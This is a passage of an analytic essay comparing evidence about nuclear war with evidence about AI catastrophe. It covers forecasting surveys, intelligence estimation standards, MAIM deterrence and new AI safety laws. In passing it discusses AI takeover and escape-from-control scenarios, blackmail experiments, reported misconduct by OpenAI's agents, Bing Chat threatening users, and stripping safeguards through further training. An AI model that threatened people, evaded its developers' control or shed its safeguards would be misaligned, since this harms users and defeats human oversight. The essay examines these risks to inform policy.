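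Extinction risk is also hard to estimate from the past. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to make the estimate, so people who look back will always find that humanity survived, however great the danger was. This matters less for a war that used a few bombs, because plenty of people would be left to record it.

The same arithmetic is almost useless for AI. The four years without a catastrophe since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 exclude only a yearly risk above 53 percent, and Laplace's rule gives 17 percent a year. Neither figure is a credible estimate of the risk from AI. The systems of 2022 could not have caused the catastrophe in question, so surviving them is very little evidence that we would survive their successors.

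### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

One way to judge forecasters of unprecedented events is by their record on ordinary ones. Herman Kahn supplied a good test in 1967, when he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. They said a responsible case could be made for every item, and that they themselves would accept 90 to 95 percent of the list.

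Richard Albright graded the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). He asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to score each forecast from 1, a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, which meant roughly "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average score was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45 of the 100 passed. The panel gave good scores to the forecasts of widespread business computing and of satellites that broadcast directly to homes, and some of its worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

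If Kahn and Wiener meant that 90 to 95 of the forecasts would come true, they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser rejects a kinder reading, that they only thought most of the items had a good chance, because the book goes on to list 25 "less likely" innovations and describes them as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". At the upper end, that means odds of five to one in favour, or a probability of about 83 percent, so if the first hundred items were more likely than these, their probability must have been higher still. This is a strong argument about the wording, although Kahn may not have chosen the words so carefully. He and Wiener also said that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

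The grading also has weaknesses. Some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were so vague that the judges could hardly agree on them, and the judges differed widely in how many forecasts they judged correct. Nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did worse than their contemporaries would have. A lenient panel might have raised the score well above 45, but it could have reached 90 only by accepting forecasts of things that plainly hadn't happened.

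The results also varied by field. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than 50 percent. Albright wondered whether Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip, had made computing easier to predict. If so, forecasters did well where they had a steady trend to extend. Although AI is a kind of computing, this record gives little reason to put extra trust in forecasts about AI, because Kahn and Wiener were predicting that machines would become cheap and common, not how the machines would affect their owners.

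### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

In 2024, Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey to date of nuclear experts on the risk of war. They asked 110 experts for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. They also asked 41 "superforecasters", people who had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments, and a sample of the American public.

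The median answer was 5 percent from the experts, 1 percent from the superforecasters and 10 percent from the public. Spread evenly over 21 years, the experts' figure is about 0.24 percent a year and the superforecasters' is about 0.05 percent. Both are far below the 3.6 percent ceiling, which covers the use of even one bomb, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't show which group is closer.

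The participants typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote thousands of words of explanation. The organisers required experts to have at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree, and asked them to nominate people who would disagree with them. Still, 40 percent of the experts were under 35, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The researchers had emailed 514 specialists directly, and those who dismiss such probability estimates probably didn't reply.

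Superforecasters have the better record, but they earned it mostly on questions that resolved within one to six months. Williams and colleagues concede there is little evidence of accuracy over decades. They tried to get some early information by asking participants to predict one another's answers and by adding questions that would resolve in 2026. Predicting others' answers tests how well participants know what a group of experts thinks, which is useful only if the experts are right.

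The survey was more informative about causes and remedies. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25 percent chance by 2030 and thought it would double the risk of a catastrophe. The median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. Two of the six general policies were clear favourites. One was a secure communications network linking all the nuclear powers, a larger version of the 1963 hotline. The other was "failsafe reviews", in which each country looks for ways its weapons could be used by mistake.

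The median expert thought the network would cut the risk by 25 percent, and the median superforecaster thought 15 percent. Applied to each group's own starting estimate of the risk, those cuts are 1.25 percentage points for the experts and 0.15 for the superforecasters, about an eightfold difference. An official could use the survey to decide which policy to try first, but it would be little help in deciding how much to pay for it.

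### Extinction by AI

The most cited probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 percent, and the AI specialists at 3 percent.

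Participants in the tournament worked in teams, read one another's reasoning and had incentives to persuade. Months of argument still barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and specialists on AI, whereas in Delphi's first trial, seven people whose initial estimates spanned a hundredfold range ended up close together. The superforecasters mostly thought the specialists had been drawn to the field by their worries, and the specialists thought the superforecasters hadn't understood how fast AI was advancing.

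The institute graded the short-term forecasts in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated the speed of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four measures of progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 percent, and the AI specialists about 25 percent. In July 2025, for example, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent.

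This counts against the 0.4 percent estimate, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. But it doesn't show that 3 percent is right, since someone could misjudge how soon AI will be able to do mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term. Kahn and Wiener made the opposite error, expecting too many inventions too soon, so technology forecasts don't always need correcting downwards.

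AI researchers give higher figures in surveys, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those they contacted. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group was asked the same question but with the cause specified as humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10 percent. This looks like the conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman found in Istanbul.

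A similar problem affected the researchers' dates. They gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same odds for the full automation of every occupation until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them all should take another 69 years. The researchers know a great deal about AI, but the survey doesn't show that they have a settled opinion about its future.

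Some people at AI companies have given even higher probabilities. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, points out that Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade is over three times what the tournament's AI specialists gave for the rest of the century. Dario Amodei has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", but that phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction, so his figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

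In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* assessed 17 threats to health in this century and put two in a separate class for their "extinction potential": nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, for instance to make biological weapons. According to Dockrill's *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (2026), the commission ranked the other 15 by how many years of healthy life better policies could save by 2100, and obesity came first, with 23.1 billion years.

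The commission took its odds for AI, 0.4 and 3 percent, from the tournament. Participants had made those forecasts four years before the commission's ranking, when ChatGPT did not yet exist. The tournament's question was also broader than the commission's category of malicious use, because it covered extinction by AI in general, including AI that escapes human control. The ranking therefore shows that a respected institution shares the worry, but it adds no new evidence about how likely such a catastrophe is.

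AI's place on the commission's list would depend on whose probability of extinction one used. If extinction took 40 years of healthy life from each of 8 billion people, ignoring everyone not yet born, a 0.4 percent chance of it would equal an expected loss of about 1.3 billion years, which would put AI near the bottom of the list. A 3 percent chance would equal about 10 billion years, still less than half of obesity's total. Hubinger's 10 percent would equal 32 billion and put AI first. The comparison is loose because the commission counted only losses that policy could prevent.

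### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from many similar cases, but there are no cases similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing it as a number makes it look more rigorous than it is.

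They accept that some forecasters are good at ordinary questions but object that this skill can't be checked for very unlikely events. A grader would need about 300 independent cases to tell a forecaster who correctly says 0.1 percent from one who wrongly says 1 percent, because even if the true probability were 1 percent, there would be a 5 percent chance that none of the 300 events happened. Tournaments mostly score questions with much less extreme odds, so a forecaster could have an excellent record and still be wrong by a factor of ten about extinction.

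They also cite a result from the Forecasting Research Institute's work with the public. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 5 percent. When the researchers asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The two answers differ by a factor of 750,000. Experts might be more consistent, but Grace's survey suggests that the way a question is asked affects their answers too.

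Defenders of the numbers reply that experts who refuse to give them still make a judgement, but one that others can't inspect. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success but told Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. A percentage would have prevented both misunderstandings, though it would not have made the underlying estimates better.

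There is also some evidence that precise numbers carry information. Forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad categories like "likely" and "unlikely". This is a good reason for intelligence agencies to use percentages for events in the coming months. Applying the finding to extinction assumes that forecasters are skilled at predicting that too, which is the point in dispute.

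The most serious reply is that a government can't avoid acting on some view of the risk. If it does nothing, it is acting as though the danger were small or beyond its control. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should look for policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is high or negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. This is sensible, and locks on nuclear weapons were worthwhile in the same way. But the value of some proposals depends on how large the risk is. A long halt to advanced AI would cost a great deal if the danger is negligible, but could be well worth it if the risk is 10 percent.

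Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median is too weak a basis for those proposals. People who would lose from a halt are entitled to better reasons than the feelings of people who chose to work on AI. The same objection applies to anyone who cites the superforecasters' 0.4 percent as grounds for doing nothing. That number is no better supported than the 3 percent, and the superforecasters were further from the correct answers on the questions that have since been resolved.

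## Where nuclear war and AI differ as subjects of evidence

The record of nuclear scenarios, estimates and war games helps in judging AI scenarios only if the two subjects are alike in ways that affect the evidence. People in Washington often assume they are alike. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds comparisons with nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric and press coverage. Critics object that AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology; *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, makes this argument.

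### How researchers use the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. The critics Hatz cites stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI changes faster than nuclear technology, that private companies lead its development, and that no event has produced agreement about AI's dangers like the agreement about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima.

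Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can be useful without a close likeness. People can use concepts from nuclear theory, such as deterrence, to describe a new rivalry and identify how it differs from the old one. They can also draw warnings from history. Because Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, since rivals would be close behind. The ambitious plans of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy also make similar plans for AI easier to discuss. This affects policy credibility by widening what officials will consider, but it provides no evidence about the danger.

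Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so her sample was unlikely to include people who thought the comparison worthless. Her argument still holds for many lessons about evidence. The conjunction fallacy, for example, comes from how people judge stories, so it probably affects stories about AI too. Hatz also repeats the warning that there has been only one nuclear age, which nobody can rerun. This is a serious problem for claims about what kept the peace, but a smaller one for claims about forecasting, because the intelligence agencies made many estimates that we can grade separately.

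### A danger that nobody has demonstrated

After August 1945 nobody had to argue that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Nuclear analysts extrapolated a long way, but they started from damage that surveyors had measured. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists as one difference that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths". This makes AI catastrophe scenarios much harder to believe. The incidents of 2026 showed some of the early steps in these scenarios, but nobody has observed the later ones.

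The years before Hiroshima are a closer match for AI. Several of the works Hatz reviewed study the period from the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 to the first test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory. Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results secret and helped alert the American government. Ignoring him because no atomic bomb had ever exploded would have been a mistake. But Szilard had measurements showing that a uranium nucleus releases extra neutrons when it splits, and physicists could use those measurements to work out whether a chain reaction was possible. Nobody can do a similar calculation to find out whether an AI system will turn against its makers.

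AI's many uses also make the warning signs harder to define. Klyman and Piliero point out that making the explosive material for a bomb takes steps that an ordinary nuclear power programme doesn't need, so inspectors know what to look for. With AI, the same system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI scenarios are therefore harder to check as events unfold, so readers should have less confidence in them, but they are also harder to rule out.

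### People and machines as the cause

A nuclear war needs people to order it, or at least to mishandle a weapon or a warning, and analysts could study how leaders had behaved in earlier crises. A scenario in which an AI takes power by its own choice also assumes that training will produce goals its developers did not intend and that the system will pursue those goals against resistance. These further assumptions make takeover scenarios harder to believe. However, deterrence relies on leaders' fear of retaliation, and nobody knows whether a misaligned system would have anything like that fear. The long nuclear peace is therefore very weak evidence that such a system would hold back.

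People remain the cause in many other AI scenarios. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model, with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. A launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when people use it maliciously. The delay may give the company time to notice a problem and withdraw the model, but it cannot recall copies that it has let people download.

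Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could help cause a war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, overwhelming them with information in a crisis and speeding up escalation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also attributes the danger to AI's effect on people. The nuclear record applies to this scenario almost directly. The officers who dismissed the false warning of 1979 could check it against independent sensors. If a single AI system had summarised the data from all those sensors, one error could have distorted every source at once. This is one of the more credible AI scenarios, because it adds a new cause to a danger that already has a history of close calls.

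### Repeated tests

Nobody could run a trial nuclear war, but researchers can test an AI model thousands of times before its release and keep testing it afterwards. This makes claims about AI easier to check. The blackmail experiments lent support to one fear, and the biology trial provided evidence against another.

Tests are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. Suppose a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests. That rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above about 0.1 percent. If people then use the model a billion times, the test results are still compatible with a million failures. Nearly all of those might be harmless, but a single failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

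The system that does the damage may also differ from the one that researchers tested. Developers replace their models within months, and Klyman and Piliero note that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. Today's tests are therefore limited evidence about a scenario set several years ahead, whether the results are frightening or reassuring. Nuclear weapons changed too, and the new design tested at Castle Bravo surprised its makers, but the people who tested a bomb generally kept control of it.

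### Who has the facts and who pays

During the Cold War, governments held most of the important facts about nuclear war. American analysts had to guess how many missiles the Soviets had, but senators could at least make the Pentagon explain its own casualty estimates. Companies hold most of the important facts about AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a top AI company earns. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release, but they don't have to comply.

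Claims about unreleased models, whether alarming or reassuring, are harder to believe because the company chooses what outsiders see. One response is to monitor computer chips, which AI developers need much as bomb-makers need uranium. Some of the works in Hatz's review recommend this, though one notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

People are also tempted to assume the worst when facts are hidden, as American analysts did about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear inspections to advise against worst-case thinking when verifying limits on AI. Inspectors can never prove that a country has hidden nothing, so an official who assumes the worst about what they might have missed would have to reject every agreement.

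RAND's main sponsor, the Air Force, stood to gain if the Soviet threat looked large. AI developers and AI safety charities pay for much of the research on AI catastrophe. Developers may profit from hype, but they could lose a great deal if it leads lawmakers to restrict AI. A charity set up to reduce the risk of extinction would lose much of its purpose if the risk proved negligible. These interests are a reason to discount alarming conclusions somewhat, particularly where outsiders can't check the work.

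Findings that go against a sponsor's interest deserve more trust. Examples include RAND's warning to the Air Force against relying on sheer numbers of bombers and OpenAI's list of its own agents' misconduct. A safety group's report that it looked for a dangerous ability and found none deserves the same trust.

### AI harm as a nuclear winter

In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objected to the comparison in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They argued that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack revives the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear winter, in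 which most of the harm would come from a complicated and uncertain chain of disruptions. They write that AI disinformation already spreads distrust, social media algorithms increase polarization, and synthetic media weaken democratic debate.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws a similar distinction. In a "decisive" catastrophe, something like an uncontrollable superintelligence takes over openly. In an "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions interact and weaken political and economic systems until those systems cross a critical threshold. The early stages of an accumulative catastrophe are easier to believe because researchers can already study disinformation. The later stages are not, because nobody has measured the point at which distrust turns into collapse, and AI is only one of many causes of polarization.

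The main problem with the nuclear winter comparison is that it leaves out the sudden loss of control that many of the statement's signatories fear. Evidence of gradual harm doesn't show that a rapid takeover is impossible, and a country could repair its public debate and still be unprepared for one. Gradual and sudden catastrophes can also occur together, as in AI 2027, where people spend years handing over factories and armed forces before the AI suddenly kills them.

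Nuclear winter is also less gradual than the comparison implies, because it would begin with a war. Its severity would depend partly on whether that war escalated. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (May 2026) asked experts whether, given the risk of escalation, scientists could even describe a nuclear war that would stay below the threshold for nuclear winter.

### AI rivalry as a nuclear standoff

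*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarise its argument that a superpower would not let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project first. They argue that, with the right stabilising measures, such threats could become a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War term for a standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

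| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to be deterred | A nuclear attack | An attempt to dominate rivals with superintelligence |
| Threat | Retaliation afterwards | Sabotage beforehand |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects and their data centres |
| What the other side must detect | An attack | Progress towards superintelligence |

The strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and making the United States more competitive. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *New proposal* promotes it with an endorsement of it as "the boldest, smartest, and most implementable approach yet". The endorsement shows that the plan has supporters but is not evidence that it would work.

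Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't observe one another's progress reliably enough for MAIM to work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. This is a serious difficulty because an improvement in software, unlike a nuclear explosion, may not be obvious.

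Suppose 5 out of 100 advanced AI projects are dangerously close to superintelligence, and a government's spies flag 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average, they would flag 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two thirds of their warnings would be false. American overestimates of Soviet missiles mostly wasted money and added to the arms race. Under MAIM, a similar mistake could lead directly to an attack on another country's data centres.

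A defender of MAIM could borrow Brodie's point that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A government that is unsure how much its rival can see may slow its AI project for fear of sabotage. But that fear restrains only the government building the AI, and doesn't stop a nervous rival from attacking a harmless project by mistake.

The Cold War also gives only limited support to the idea that a country that has fallen behind will strike first. Ferguson, a historian, compares the current American lead in AI to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect". He suggests that China might act early, perhaps by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and the chip factories that American AI companies depend on. In the 1940s the Soviet Union spied on the American bomb programme and built its own bomb instead of attacking, though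 it had no practical way to destroy the American factories.

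## Written standards of evidence for catastrophe claims

American intelligence agencies have written rules for making claims from incomplete evidence, partly because some of their estimates were badly wrong. Lawmakers have recently begun to write rules on what evidence AI developers must collect and publish.

### A "serious possibility" in Yugoslavia

In March 1951, three years after Yugoslavia's break with Moscow, the American agencies concluded that an attack on the country that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent was on the CIA board that had worked on the estimate. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had assumed much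 lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

The board had agreed on a phrase without agreeing on how likely an invasion was. *NIE 29/1* (1951), a follow-up estimate, repeated the phrase anyway. The Soviet Union never invaded Yugoslavia. That outcome would be mildly surprising if the forecast meant 80 percent and unsurprising if it meant 20 percent, so nobody can tell how good the estimate was.

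Kent explained the difficulty with the example of an officer describing an aerial photograph of an airfield. The officer can state the length of the runway as a fact. The statement that the airfield is military is a judgement from strong evidence. Any statement about whether the country will lengthen the runway is close to a guess, because its leaders may not have decided yet. Many claims about an AI catastrophe are also close to guesses, since they concern systems that nobody has built.

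Kent wanted analysts to use a small set of phrases, each with a fixed range of odds. He reserved the bare word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would know to prepare for them. Some of his colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. In its introduction to a later reprint of Kent's essay, the CIA concedes that his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail". But the problem he was trying to solve was real. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found that people generally agreed about "probable" but disagreed a good deal about other terms.

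Officials also demanded estimates that nobody could make. Kent wrote that if an analyst said Chinese missile numbers for 1970 were unknowable, the official would threaten to ask someone who knew even less. Analysts sometimes responded by calling their figures planning assumptions. They once had to draw up tables showing how a country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist, and they printed a warning across the tables in red in case somebody separated them from the text. Kahn's table of recovery times after a nuclear war would have benefited from a similar warning.

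### Directive 203

The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction led Congress to require regular reviews of the agencies' analysis. The resulting rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments, contains nine standards for analysts' work. Among other things, analysts must:

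- describe how good their sources are, including any motives or bias;
- explain what makes a judgement uncertain and what new evidence would change it;
- separate information from assumptions, and say what follows if an important assumption is wrong;
- consider other explanations and outcomes, especially when an unlikely event could do great damage;
- explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones;
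- make difficult judgements even at the risk of being wrong.

Under these rules, the analysts behind the missile gap estimates would have had to say that their figures depended on a crash programme nobody had observed. The rule about earlier judgements is weaker than the ten-year comparison that CIA reviewers recommended in 1989.

The directive also has a scale of probability much like Kent's.

| Term in Directive 203 | Probability | Kent's nearest term |
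|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain, 87–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | none |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable, 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even, 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not, 20–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | none |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not, 2–12% |

This scale works poorly for catastrophes. An analyst could use "almost no chance" for both the nuclear experts' 5 percent and the superforecasters' 1 percent for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The superforecasters' 0.4 percent for extinction by AI is below the bottom of the scale. Kent had noticed a similar problem when he wrote that a 30 percent chance of something important matters a great deal, but calling it "improbable" makes it sound negligible. Analysts should therefore give the probability of a catastrophe as a number.

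Analysts who state a level of confidence must put it in a separate sentence from the probability. Probability describes the event, and confidence describes the evidence for the judgement. Someone could think an AI takeover very unlikely and still have low confidence in that view, because no tested theory supports it. A paper from the National Intelligence University says that putting the directive into practice "has been a struggle" because the directive did not define levels of confidence, so agencies used the term inconsistently. *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) also finds many problems with the scale that reviewers use to check whether reports meet the standards.

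There is limited evidence that such rules improve accuracy. Tournament forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them, which suggests that even well-defined terms lose information that percentages keep. This work did not test the rules on sources, assumptions and alternatives, which are meant to improve the reasoning behind the number. Those rules do at least help a reader find the weak point in an argument.

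### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, is the main international attempt to apply common standards to AI. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may adopt ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but they may leave people exposed to serious dangers if they wait for conclusive evidence.

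The quality of the evidence varies with the risk. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. For risks that depend on future abilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but that the relevant abilities were improving.

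They based that conclusion on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not account for OpenAI's disclosures about its rogue agents or METR's findings about faster progress at Anthropic. Neither shows that AI systems can now escape human control, but an official who relied on the February report would have missed both. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, lead writers Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that they issued an early update to the previous edition because one report a year was too slow.

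### How much evidence is enough

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers made a similar argument that year in a statement on Stanford RegLab's website. They argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, because a law that misunderstands its target may do more harm than good. This is a sensible rule for costly measures such as a ban or a long halt.

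After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of the options. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that governments should not wait for observed harm. They also counted historical comparisons, models, simulations and tests in which people try to make a system misbehave as evidence. They pointed out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause great harm without seeing one explode.

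The example is true, but it makes theoretical predictions about AI seem better supported than they are, because they aren't based on measurements like those the physicists had. Bommasani and colleagues are right to accept predictions as evidence, but a prediction deserves only as much weight as the theory it relies on.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding strong evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some effects of AI are also hard to measure in a laboratory. A long run without accidents can give engineers false confidence, and the space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful missions before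 it broke up in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which exaggerated scientific doubt to delay regulation. They note that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to for-profit companies that the original statement did not disclose. The statement was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should have known about those interests, but a demand for better evidence can be reasonable even when it benefits the people making it. The tobacco comparison is weaker than it seems because tobacco companies denied a danger that researchers had already documented, whereas the evidence for an AI takeover is incomplete.

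Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it, for instance by making them assess risks, keep records and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because they produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 process measures, and by its authors' count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States one.

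This removes much of the evidence dilemma, because a government can require information without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Process rules do add paperwork. Casper and colleagues call it "practically negligible" beside the risks, but that assumes the risks are large. Regulated companies can also gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit, a danger that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) calls "information capture".

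### What developers must now do

Most of the new rules govern process. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting binding duties under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to identifying the large-scale risks of their most advanced models and writing scenarios for each risk. They must then test the model, analyze how the harm could occur, estimate the risk and keep monitoring after release. They must also set criteria for acceptable risk, use them to decide whether to go ahead, and send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. Kahn had to defend writing scenarios against ridicule, whereas in Europe it can now help an AI company show that it obeys the law.

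The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a less strict successor to the bill Newsom had vetoed. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that certain developers must publish their safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. According to a summary by BillTrack50,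 a service that tracks legislation, developers must report those incidents within 15 days, and the law classes developers as large if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers only certain causes, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Because the threshold is far below human extinction, officials can apply the law without deciding whether AI could kill everyone. But the single-incident requirement excludes accumulative catastrophes, which build up from many smaller disruptions.

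OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. A 15-day rule would have roughly halved that delay, but the breach might not have counted as a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt. Near misses are some of the best evidence about whether safeguards work, so a law that left them out would collect too little of it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar purpose. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the act was also written to cover only large developers of the most advanced models.

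### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms in Britain have to write them. The author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives evidence for each.

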